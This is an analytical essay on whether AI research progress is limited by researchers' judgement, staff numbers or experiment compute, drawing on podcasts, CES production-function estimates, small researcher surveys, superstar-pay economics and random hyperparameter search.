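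If each test takes a week, trying ten changes one after another takes ten weeks, while a yolo run tries them all at once. But one bad change can spoil the run, and the team may not be able to tell which one it was. A modest difference in how well researchers judge each change can therefore make a large difference to whether the run succeeds. Suppose the changes succeed or fail independently and the run works only if all ten are sound. A researcher with an 80% chance of being right about each change will succeed about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). At 97%, the run will succeed about three times in four.

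Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, described this contrast on the Lex Fridman Podcast in early 2025 (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*). He said some researchers work through the options methodically, while others look at the data and have a feeling for what will work. His main example was OpenAI in 2022, which by his account put all its compute into GPT-4 for many months, using a design that few people elsewhere believed in. Patel is an outside analyst, and "all" may be an exaggeration.

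His fellow guest Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, gave a less dramatic picture. Labs find an evaluation on which their model does badly, fix that weakness, and repeat. They learn which hyperparameters work from many small runs, which often fail. On his account, labs become confident enough to take a big gamble by first running a long series of dull experiments.

### Judgement goes out of date

Oliver Sourbut's essay *You Can't Skip Exploration* argues that most research taste comes from experience in a particular field, though some of it, such as open-mindedness and the habit of planning for surprises, carries over between fields. An expert who moves to a new field almost always has to spend time in it before contributing much.

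Sourbut compares taste to capital, because people build it up and it loses value. It loses value when people get older or distracted, and when the research frontier moves and their old intuitions no longer apply. This takes a long time in a slow field but can happen very quickly in AI. Someone with an excellent feel for the models of three years ago may be wrong about today's.

Suppose a team runs 100 experiments a year, each of which adds one unit to its taste, and half of its taste goes out of date every year. Its taste will settle at 200 units, because at that level the team gains 100 units a year and loses 100. If the team then stopped experimenting, its taste would fall to 100 units after one year and 50 after two. If it ran 200 experiments a year instead, its taste would settle at 400.

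This complicates the dispute, because research effort is taste times throughput, and throughput also produces taste. Doubling the number of experiments would eventually double the team's taste too, quadrupling its research effort. A real team would gain less, since it would learn less from its two-hundredth experiment of the year than from its tenth. But a lab that is short of judgement could still get more of it, after a delay, by hiring engineers to run more experiments. A shortage of chips would also limit how fast the lab's judgement can grow. It is hard to separate the effects of taste and throughput by comparing labs, because the labs that run the most experiments will tend to have the most experienced researchers.

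Experiments build judgement only if somebody studies the results. Douglas said that most people would be surprised how much of the work is understanding what went wrong. Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, recalls spending a month testing, one by one, decisions he had made by intuition while working on deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports. He learned things about training that he would otherwise have missed. A lab that ran ten times as many experiments but had nobody to study the results would gain little judgement from them.

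Sourbut also warns against underestimating throughput. Wright's law describes how manufacturing costs fall in a regular way as a company produces more units. Sourbut speculates that this happens mostly where organisations already choose and interpret their experiments about as well as they can, and are still limited by how many they run.

### What researchers at the labs say

Douglas gave the clearest statement of the judgement view by somebody inside a lab. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that many researchers have long lists of ideas, and that the hard part is deciding which to pursue on very imperfect information. He thought compute and taste limited his team more than engineering did. He asked why AI labs did not add hundreds or thousands of people if engineering work was so valuable. Google employed around 180,000, many of them excellent software engineers.

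Douglas partly acknowledged a gap in this argument. He said that more people would obviously be better, but that using so many was a very complex organisational problem. The reason Google did not put thousands more engineers on Gemini may therefore be only that the parallelisation penalty is severe. That would still count against hiring as a way to speed up research, but it would not show that taste is the scarce input.

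Douglas had also heard that Alec Radford, who did much of OpenAI's pioneering work, mostly tried ideas in a simple notebook program while somebody else turned them into production code. If true, OpenAI thought Radford's choices worth a second person's labour. But Douglas said that the best researchers he had seen could all try experiments extremely fast, and that "cycle time separates people". That speed depends partly on engineering skill, and it gives a researcher more results to learn from.

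Others disagreed more directly. In the same conversation, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic said that his team, which studies what happens inside models, had plenty of ideas but that a lack of talented engineers was a big bottleneck. Jiayi Weng of OpenAI, speaking to the interview programme WhyNotTV (2026), agreed that sound infrastructure mattered rather than new algorithms, and guessed that bugs might explain why some labs' models were worse. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, thought his team's bottleneck had moved from finding the ideal approach to getting obviously useful things done in a complicated organisation, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of their interview. Shah added that research taste still mattered.

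These people were describing different work. Weng builds infrastructure, Shah's team has to fit safety features into a product with hundreds of interacting constraints, and Douglas had worked mainly on making models run efficiently. We can conclude at most that the bottleneck varies between teams, and that judgement is a plausible bottleneck for teams looking for better ways to train large models.

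Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou wrote in *Meta Superintelligence* (July 2025) that Meta had fallen behind other labs despite seemingly unlimited resources. Money buys both engineers and chips, so this counts against the idea that Meta lacked only engineers or only chips. Poor choice of experiments could explain why it fell behind, but so could poor leadership or poor data.

### Luck and hindsight

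The people with a reputation for judgement may just have been lucky. If GPT-4 had failed, the decision to stake everything on it would have looked reckless. Lex Fridman suggested to his guests that some of the success in yolo runs was luck. Patel replied that it was skill, whatever one called it, but he didn't say how to tell skill from luck.

Hindsight also makes the winning idea look more obvious than it was. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, told Sequoia Capital that the company had been convinced something in that direction would work. But the path was never clear, and much of the research over several years failed. His colleague Hunter Lightman had been less convinced at the start. OpenAI's persistence may have been good judgement, but people at a company that persisted with an idea that never worked would have been just as convinced.

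A short track record is real but limited evidence of good judgement. Suppose that 50 researchers out of 1,000 have unusually good judgement and win half of their ambitious bets, while the other 950 win a quarter of theirs. After three bets each, about 6 of the 50 and 15 of the 950 will have won all three. A perfect record therefore raises the chance that a researcher has unusually good judgement from 5% to about 30%, but most people with perfect records would still be ordinary researchers who had been lucky. A lab that hired only people with perfect records would also miss about 44 of the 50 researchers with unusually good judgement.

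Longer records are much more informative. If someone won six bets out of six, the probability that they had unusual judgement would be about 77%. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, the host credits Shazeer, a Google researcher, with inventing or co-inventing the main techniques behind modern language models. Luck alone is unlikely to explain so many successes, even though the list leaves out any failures and the help he had.

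Small experiments give more chances to check a researcher's judgement. If a researcher predicts the outcomes of 100 of them and gets 60 right, when guessing would get 50 on average, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is about 3%. A lab could collect such a record within months. But a researcher who is good at predicting small experiments may be no better than others at choosing a direction for the next two years.

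If success were all luck, labs would gain nothing from choosing experiments carefully and should run as many as they could. Progress would then be limited by staff or compute, whichever limits the number of experiments. The best argument for the judgement view is that judgement matters most when a few rare successes account for nearly all progress. But rare successes are also the hardest to tell from luck, which is a further difficulty for the view.

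## The case that experiment compute limits both

People on both sides of the dispute assume that a lab could make faster progress on its existing chips if it had more engineers, or engineers with better judgement. Those who think compute is the limit argue that a large lab already has more good ideas than its chips can test, and enough people to code them. One AI researcher, in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), said that experiments were already queuing for compute, so even abundant extra labour would not speed things up enormously.

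More engineers would only lengthen the queue of experiments waiting for chips. Better engineers would shorten it at first by catching bugs and dropping weak experiments, but they would run out of waste to remove. As ideas got harder to find, progress on the same number of chips would then slow, regardless of how many people the lab had or how good they were.

### How far labour can go on fixed compute

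Economists describe this kind of limit with a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of algorithmic progress, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour. Each equals 1 at today's level, so *L* = 10 means ten times today's labour. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters at today's levels. If α is 0.5, 1% more compute speeds up progress by 0.5%, and so does 1% more labour. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is below zero, σ is below 1, and the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck.

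Suppose ρ is −0.4 and a lab adds labour without buying any chips. *K* stays at 1, while *L*^ρ = 1/*L*^0.4 shrinks towards zero. This leaves only α inside the brackets, so *Y* rises towards a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's rate of progress, however many researchers the lab adds.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
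|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

In each of the last four rows, a tenfold increase in labour speeds up progress by a factor of between 2.4 and 3.2, so a lab that had never increased its labour by more than that could hardly tell which row applied to it. The rows differ greatly only after larger increases, which no lab has experienced with human staff.

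The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. If that weight were two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.4 would fall from 5.7 to 2.8. With a weight of one-third, it would rise to about 16.

### Are labs like factories?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argued for a compute bottleneck using evidence from other industries, because nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research at the time. The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that a bottleneck this strong would end a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software ever faster on the same hardware, before efficiency improved tenfold.

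The ceiling limits the speed of progress, not the total, so that conclusion does not follow from the ceiling alone. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, a lab working five times as fast would improve them 243-fold in a year (3⁵). The total improvement would stay below tenfold only if ideas also very quickly became harder to find.

Epoch AI also noted that experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency had both been growing three- to fourfold a year in AI, faster than in the other software fields it had studied. This suggests that experiments matter, but the same investment could have paid for more chips, more researchers and better algorithms. Epoch AI acknowledged that its evidence was poor and that AI research might have an elasticity of 1 or more, in which case there would be no ceiling.

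Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide to AI labs. Studies of factories often cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas automation could multiply a lab's labour by thousands. Most also measure short-run effects. Over longer periods, companies reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Davidson thought that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in weeks. AI labs can also test ideas on smaller models, which has no equivalent in a factory that makes washing machines.

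Davidson's most important reason, by his own rough ranking, was that labs can improve AI in several ways and need only one that does not depend on compute-heavy experiments. They might learn enough from small experiments, for instance, or build better software around existing models. He also thought the manufacturing figure set the ceiling too low. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he thought a ceiling below a tenfold speed-up was implausible, and one below a 30-fold speed-up somewhat implausible. He therefore put ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is an informed guess, and Davidson himself suggested that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling. He gave a 10–40% chance that AI developers would at some point achieve a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without needing more hardware.

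### A hundred million times more compute

The history of AI is more relevant than the history of factories. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the forum version of Davidson's essay, estimated that compute for experiments had grown about 100-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that helped start the boom in deep learning. By the same estimate, research labour had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but only about 100-fold after allowing for the parallelisation penalty and differences in quality.

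The CES formula treats the two inputs alike, so scarce labour should limit the value of compute just as scarce compute limits the value of labour. Suppose both had equal weight in 2012 and ρ was −0.4. After compute had grown 100-million-fold and labour 100-fold, doubling every lab's experiment compute would have sped up progress by only about a quarter of 1%. Labs would have had almost no reason to buy more chips for research. But they bought as many as they could, and their researchers still asked for more. Labour had therefore not become an absolute limit, and a ρ as low as −0.4 cannot be right for this version of the formula.

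Davidson found this compelling, but thought that a different version of the compute view survived it. A lab may be limited by how many experiments it can run at close to the scale of its largest models, for example at 1% of the compute of its biggest training run, rather than by its total compute. If its total compute and its biggest training run both grow 1,000-fold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Davidson guessed that their number had fallen slightly in ten years while effective labour had grown about tenfold. With equal starting weights and a ρ of −0.4, that much extra labour would have made progress about 2.4 times as fast, and unlimited labour could make it only another 2.3 times as fast. Compute would then be the tighter bottleneck, but hiring would still help.

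In his essay, he had used the same trend to argue against the compute view. Training runs had grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so he reasoned that near-frontier experiments must have become scarcer, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed. One commenter doubted that such experiments had become scarcer within each lab. A company that now spends $100 million on training a model instead of $1 million could still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the new model's size, for another $50 million. Neither he nor the commenter had figures for how many such experiments labs had run.

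The near-frontier version also implies that, if today's labour and compute are roughly in balance, a lab whose researchers thought ten times more slowly would have far more compute than it could use. Extra chips would then be nearly worthless to it. Davidson doubted that, because the lab could still run all its experiments at a larger scale or use software to search through many designs. He thought this objection was probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, but not a decisive one.

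### Estimates from four labs

We can measure σ from how labs split their research budgets between compute and researchers. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs respond by spending a larger share of their budgets on compute, that suggests it can replace some labour, and σ is above 1. If the share falls, the two are complements, and σ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this reasoning to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They estimated σ from the equation

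ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the average wage and *r* is the price of a unit of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by about σ%.

With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute and that there would be no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well results carry over from smaller experiments. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

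The same behaviour can produce both results. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while wages and staff stay the same, and the biggest training run grows 100-fold. The lab buys 100 times as much research compute, which lets it run as many near-frontier experiments as before. σ is 2 when measured in raw compute, because the lab responded to a tenfold fall in price by buying 100 times as much. It is 0 when measured in experiments, because each experiment now costs ten times as much (100 times the compute at a tenth of the price) and the lab still runs the same number. The disagreement is therefore about what a lab needs compute for, and more data of the same kind would not settle it.

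The data on research compute, which matter most here, are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that if the ratio did change, the near-frontier estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

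The raw-compute estimate of σ has problems too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 330 times today's pace, but the margin of error includes values above 1, which imply no ceiling. Adding the size of training runs to the equation also changed the estimate completely, which Whitfill and Wu point out should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

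They also treated all employees as equally skilled, and their headcounts include staff who do no research. They estimated how well more staff can replace compute, so their results cannot show whether people with better judgement could.

Economists have not settled the question since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, depending on how strongly it complements the capabilities of AI models. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* favours more AI researchers over better ones, but it counts only the compute that runs those researchers. The paper leaves the compute for their experiments to future work.

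### What researchers would do with 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies who run experiments. It asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the AI copies would run on additional chips.

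The researchers expected progress to be roughly 2 to 20 times as fast, and most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. They also estimated how much particular improvements by the AI copies would speed up the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
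| 1 | 1.5–3 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5–2 times | Less than from no bugs | More than from no bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2–5 times | 2–4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5–10 times | 2–5 times | 2–5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3–10 times | 1.05 times | 1.1–1.15 times | 1.15–1.2 times |

These forecasts do little to narrow down ρ. With equal weights, 900 times the labour would make progress 4.8 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2, and both figures fall within the researchers' range. If ρ is zero, progress would be 30 times as fast, which is outside the range. But with a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, 30 copies would do the work of only about 5.5, and the speed-up at a ρ of zero would drop to 13 times. The forecasts are five people's guesses about a hypothetical company. Forethought found the five through its interviewers' professional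 networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

Their suggestions for getting more out of the same chips are more informative than their totals. Some of them used "bugs" to mean both coding errors and experiments whose results show the team that its question was confused. One researcher thought that avoiding all such mistakes would save a great deal of compute. AI researchers could also watch every run continuously and stop it as soon as it had answered the question. Some work needs little compute anyway, such as writing better prompts or fine-tuning (further training a finished model for a particular use). One researcher believed that a shortage of talent held back fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips did.

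The researchers disagreed about smaller experiments. Coding time usually limits how many of these can be run, so faster coding would allow many more. But one researcher warned that small tests would miss some techniques, such as training on human feedback, which might not improve OpenAI's early GPT-2 model even though it works with GPT-4. Similarly, a University of Chicago team reported in an article for Epoch AI that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If future advances are like these, there is a limit to how much labour can reduce the compute an idea needs.

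### Is judgement subject to the same ceiling?

Many of the savings the interviewees described, such as recognising a confused question or stopping a run at the right time, depend on judgement. On the strict compute view, there is still a limit to how much such judgement can speed up progress. In Davidson's account of the CES formula, *L* covers all thinking, however many researchers do it and however clever they are, so with a ρ of −0.4 even perfect judgement could never make progress more than 5.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Model instead multiplies the number of experiments by the researchers' taste to get the rate of progress. If *Y* in the CES formula stands only for the number of experiments, unlimited labour could still run no more than 5.7 times as many, but a lab that also doubled its taste would progress up to 11.3 times as fast. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent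 a software intelligence explosion?* took this second view, arguing that smarter researchers speed up progress by choosing better experiments and learning more from each.

Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much better researchers could get at choosing experiments. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought that many people were already good at this, and that random variation in the results limited how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments were probably worth far more than the rest, so a company with abundant AI labour might pick more of the valuable ones. Better judgement can make up for many missing chips if the second researcher is right, but if the first is right, a lab short of compute can do little except buy more chips.

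A shortage of compute weakens both versions of the case for headcount, because new engineers mostly prepare experiments that then have to wait. It strengthens the case for judgement, as long as some experiments are much better than others and somebody can tell which. With a ρ of −0.4, for example, a lab would need about five times the staff to match the effect of doubling what each run yields. A poor experiment also sets a lab back more when its chips are always busy than when some are idle, because it delays a better one.

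## How much do researchers differ in judgement?

Suppose a lab's best researcher chose experiments that yielded 10% more than the median researcher's. If everyone at the lab chose that well, progress would be 10% faster. With enough chips and a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, the lab could get the same gain by hiring 21% more people, so judgement could hardly be its main limit. If the best researcher's experiments yielded 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's, the lab would need almost 14 times as many people to match the gain.

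The gap between researchers gives only a minimum for how much judgement could matter, because even the best humans may be bad at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe they are, and think AI systems at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at this alone, partly because they see no sharp fall in the returns to ability at the top of the human range. This is a guess, since nobody has built such systems. Differences between living researchers should be easier to measure, but so far people have mostly estimated them by asking researchers or looking at their pay.

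### Two small surveys

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there rather than the median person. They had guessed a factor of 4 themselves. The median answer was 6.25, including a factor of 3.25 for choosing experiments. If the factors multiply, everything else, such as faster coding, accounts for a factor of about 1.9.

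A real company already has some excellent people, so it would gain less than 6.25-fold from raising everyone to the level of the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the gain at 2.5-fold, the square root of 6.25. This implies that a real company is already 2.5 times as productive as one staffed entirely by median researchers.

Their group's later AI Futures Model sets the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best of 1,000, at 3.7 times the median. The modellers also had a survey of 12 people, whose answers let them compare top researchers with those at the median and the 90th percentile. They assume that taste follows a lognormal distribution, in which each standard deviation (a standard unit of spread) above the median multiplies taste by the same amount, here about 1.5. The survey answers fitted this assumption well, since the multiplier per standard deviation was nearly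 the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top.

But "the top" could mean the best of 1,000 researchers or the best of 100, and the modellers checked the fit for both. The difference matters for the size of the gap:

| Researcher | Taste if 3.7 is the best of 1,000 | Taste if 3.7 is the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90th percentile | 1.7 | 2.1 |
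| 99th percentile | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.7 | 5.7 |

Neither survey supports a precise figure. The eight people in the first survey were friends of two forecasters who already expected a large gap. Even with a random sample of eight, we could say with about 93% confidence only that the true median lay between the second-lowest and second-highest answers. Respondents also had to imagine a company where everyone is as good as the best, since nobody has ever worked at one. And they had to infer their colleagues' judgement from track records, which differ more than the people do because of luck.

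The ratio of the best human researcher's taste to the median researcher's strongly affects forecasts about AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median. Because these leads multiply, a ratio of 3.7 would give such a system about 51 times the median researcher's taste (3.7³), while a ratio of 2 would give it only 8 times.

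*TASTE* is a benchmark based on experienced researchers' preferences between AI safety research proposals. When the researchers had only medium or weak confidence in their preferences, they agreed about as often as chance would produce. Either they could not tell which proposal was better, or they wanted different things from research. This gives some reason to doubt that good judgement is a single skill that some people have more of, since people with more of it should often agree. The benchmark records preferences about safety research, so it cannot show who would have been right about an experiment in training a large model.

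### What pay can tell us

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite salary differences as evidence that researchers vary a lot. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of yearly pay, from around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a few stars at leading labs. Most of the stars' colleagues earn about $1 million. Meta allegedly offered $100 million packages to recruit top researchers from OpenAI. If pay were proportional to ability, a $30 million researcher would be 30 times as good as a $1 million colleague, a gap about eight times as large as the one in the AI Futures Model.

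Epoch AI argues that we should expect huge differences in pay even if the stars are only slightly better. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work can reach a big market, and that several ordinary workers are a poor substitute for one excellent worker. Popular music meets both conditions, because any number of people can stream the same song, and a Taylor Swift fan who misses her concert can't make up for it by going to two concerts by somebody else. Epoch AI estimates that Swift earned $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while several other very popular singers earned $5–25 million, though she probably isn't several times as good. Truck drivers, by contrast, serve one client at a time, and those at the 90th percentile earn only 1.4 times the median, compared with 4.2 times for actors.

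AI research seems to meet the first condition, since nearly a billion ChatGPT users share the same few models and one improvement can reach them all. To explain the second, Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. A second very good researcher adds nothing, because they would get insights from the same two experiments as the first. If each insight is worth $50 million to the lab, the superstar is worth up to $50 million more than the first very good researcher, despite being only one and a half times as good.

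This example depends heavily on the very good researchers all having the same insights. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of learning something from each experiment, two of them together would learn something from 3.6 of the ten on average, more than the superstar's three. Five would learn something from 6.7. The lab could then replace its superstar with a few cheaper people, and the superstar effect would largely disappear. Real researchers are probably somewhere in between, since they have read the same papers but don't all think alike.

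Having many star researchers could also lower each one's pay. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search for ideas independently and the easily found ideas run out. The value of adding another researcher of the same quality then drops exponentially.

If Epoch AI is right, pay is a poor guide to how much researchers differ, but judgement could still limit progress more than headcount does. In the ten-experiment example, judgement is the tighter limit because the lab cannot get the third insight by hiring more very good people. Even so, better judgement would make the lab only 50% more productive, far less than a 30-fold gap in pay might suggest.

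Labs may also pay stars for things other than judgement. A top researcher knows the results of experiments that rival companies have not run and that could be very expensive to repeat. Many stars also manage teams. Noam Brown, Epoch AI's example of a researcher whom two lesser ones could not replace, recently described himself as a manager.

Competition between companies pushes pay up further. Epoch AI suggests that the company that wins the race to automate human work might gain tens of trillions of dollars a year. Even with a prize of only $10 trillion, a $100 million offer would break even if it raised the company's chance of winning by 0.001 percentage points. A company could therefore rationally make that offer to somebody only a little better than the next candidate. It could also be wrong about how much good researchers matter.

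Even if a gap in productivity is real, it may come partly or wholly from skills other than judgement. Suppose a researcher is 1.5 times as good as the median at coding, at running large clusters of chips and at choosing experiments. If these advantages multiply, the researcher is about 3.4 times as productive, but judgement is only one of the three factors.

Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality directly. It considers METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, a valiant effort, but the tasks are small and isolated, such as fine-tuning GPT-2. A lab's real projects can involve millions of lines of code, unclear goals and a lot of coordination. TasteVal is closer to what we need, but its expert baseline does not measure how far a typical researcher falls short of the best.

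### Small labs that keep up with large ones

When a small lab matches a much larger one, its people seem to be choosing better experiments. The usual example is DeepSeek, which was far smaller than OpenAI when it released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding problems.

But DeepSeek already knew that training a model to reason at length works, which OpenAI had spent years finding out. Suppose a leading lab has to explore 20 directions to find one that succeeds. A follower that has seen the result might need to explore only two. It would catch up with a tenth of the experiments even if its researchers had the same judgement as the leader's. A small lab that got there first would be much better evidence of superior judgement. We would also need to count the small labs that tried to keep up and failed, which few people have heard of.

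Data on staff and compute are too poor for a careful comparison. An apparent difference in progress per researcher could easily come from errors in the headcounts or compute estimates when the figures are as rough as those Whitfill and Wu had to use for their four labs.

Better data would not settle the question either. Suppose a lab with a tenth of its rival's staff and the same number of chips makes equally fast progress. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, the rival's larger staff does only about 3.2 times as much work, so a 3.2-fold advantage in judgement would explain the result. But the small lab might instead have better engineers, or the large one might be so short of chips that its extra staff add nothing. Comparing finished models has a similar problem. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with far less training compute, but that comparison leaves out the experiments OpenAI ran to make this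 possible.

Following researchers who change labs might help. If progress sped up at the new lab and slowed at the old one, their judgement could be the reason. But they would also bring trade secrets, and a company willing to pay $100 million for a researcher may be buying more chips at the same time.

### Whose judgement counts

Even if we knew every researcher's taste, we would still need a way to combine those values into one for the lab. The AI Futures Model uses the mean, which is about 1.09 times the median under its assumptions about how taste varies. If a lab of 1,000 people replaced its best researcher, whose taste is 3.7 times the median, with a median one, its progress would slow by only about a quarter of 1%.

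That is probably too little, because leading researchers choose other people's directions as well as their own experiments. In a lab of 500 researchers, one who doubles the value of their own experiments adds 0.2% to the lab's progress, while a research director who finds a direction that makes everyone's experiments twice as valuable doubles the lab's progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland implicitly gave the best people much more influence in their earlier forecast. They assumed that a real company was 2.5 times as productive as one made up of median researchers. If we similarly take the square root of their 3.25 figure for choosing experiments, a real lab's taste is about 1.8, well above the 1.09 that the mean produces. The group's two models therefore differ considerably on how much a lab benefits from its best people. The group had intended to replace the mean in the later model but did not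 get to it in time.

One alternative is to weight each researcher's taste by the compute they control. Suppose the 1% of researchers with the best taste decide how to use half the experiment compute, and everyone else shares the other half equally. With the AI Futures Model's spread of taste, the top 1% average about 3.1 and the rest about 1.07, so the lab's taste is about 2.1. Nobody outside the labs knows how they divide their compute, so any choice of weights is also a guess.

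A lab cannot simply adopt the taste of its best researcher, though. One person can't examine hundreds of experiments a month, and a director who no longer runs any may be relying on intuitions from older models. Directors also spread their mistakes to everyone who works under them. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that if AI researchers were all copies of the best one, a similar loss could cut the speed of research by anything from 5% to about three-quarters. A lab may also misjudge who its best researcher is and promote somebody who was merely lucky.

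AI agents could change how much each researcher's judgement counts by letting some researchers direct far more work than others. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices it charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. These figures don't measure how well researchers choose what the agents do. If the heaviest users have the best judgement, agents bring the lab's taste closer to that of its best people, but if they are merely the most enthusiastic, the lab may run many more ordinary experiments.

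How useful an AI system with only median judgement would be also depends on whether a lab's progress is determined by its researchers' mean judgement or by the best judgement among them. If the system made the choices for everyone below the median, the mean would rise from 1.09 to about 1.23, a gain of 12%. A lab whose best researchers already set the direction for everyone would gain much less.

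## Can many cheap experiments replace judgement?

A lab that can't tell which of ten experiments is best can still run all ten, using ten times the compute. That is practical if each run takes five minutes on one chip, but not if each takes a month on 10,000 chips. How much judgement matters therefore depends on how much compute each trial takes and whether the lab can trust the scores.

### Random search

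Random sampling can find a good combination of hyperparameters without testing most of them. If 5% of the combinations are good, a team that tries 60 at random has a 95% chance of hitting at least one good one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). That chance is practically the same whether there are 3,500 combinations or the 3.5 billion cited in the case for judgement, which came from twenty hyperparameters with three settings each.

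*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) explains why random trials usually beat a grid. Suppose a team can run nine trials to set the learning rate and the weight decay (a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero). Only the learning rate matters much, but the team doesn't know that. A three-by-three grid tests three learning rates, each of them three times, while nine random trials test nine. If good learning rates make up a tenth of the range, the grid has about a 30% chance of including one, and the random trials have a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹).

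Random search's advantage over grid search grows with every hyperparameter that turns out not to matter. With three hyperparameters, a grid of three values each takes 27 trials but tests only three learning rates, whereas 27 random trials have a 94% chance of including a good one. Random search therefore replaces one piece of judgement, because the team no longer has to know in advance which hyperparameter is important. But somebody still has to decide which hyperparameters to vary and over what range, and sampling more learning rates won't produce a new idea such as sparse attention.

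Random search also needs good combinations to be fairly common. At the rates Lourie and colleagues found, a 95% chance of finding a good combination requires about 37 trials for a model with 4 million parameters and ten for a model with 134 million. If only one combination in a million were good, it would require about three million trials.

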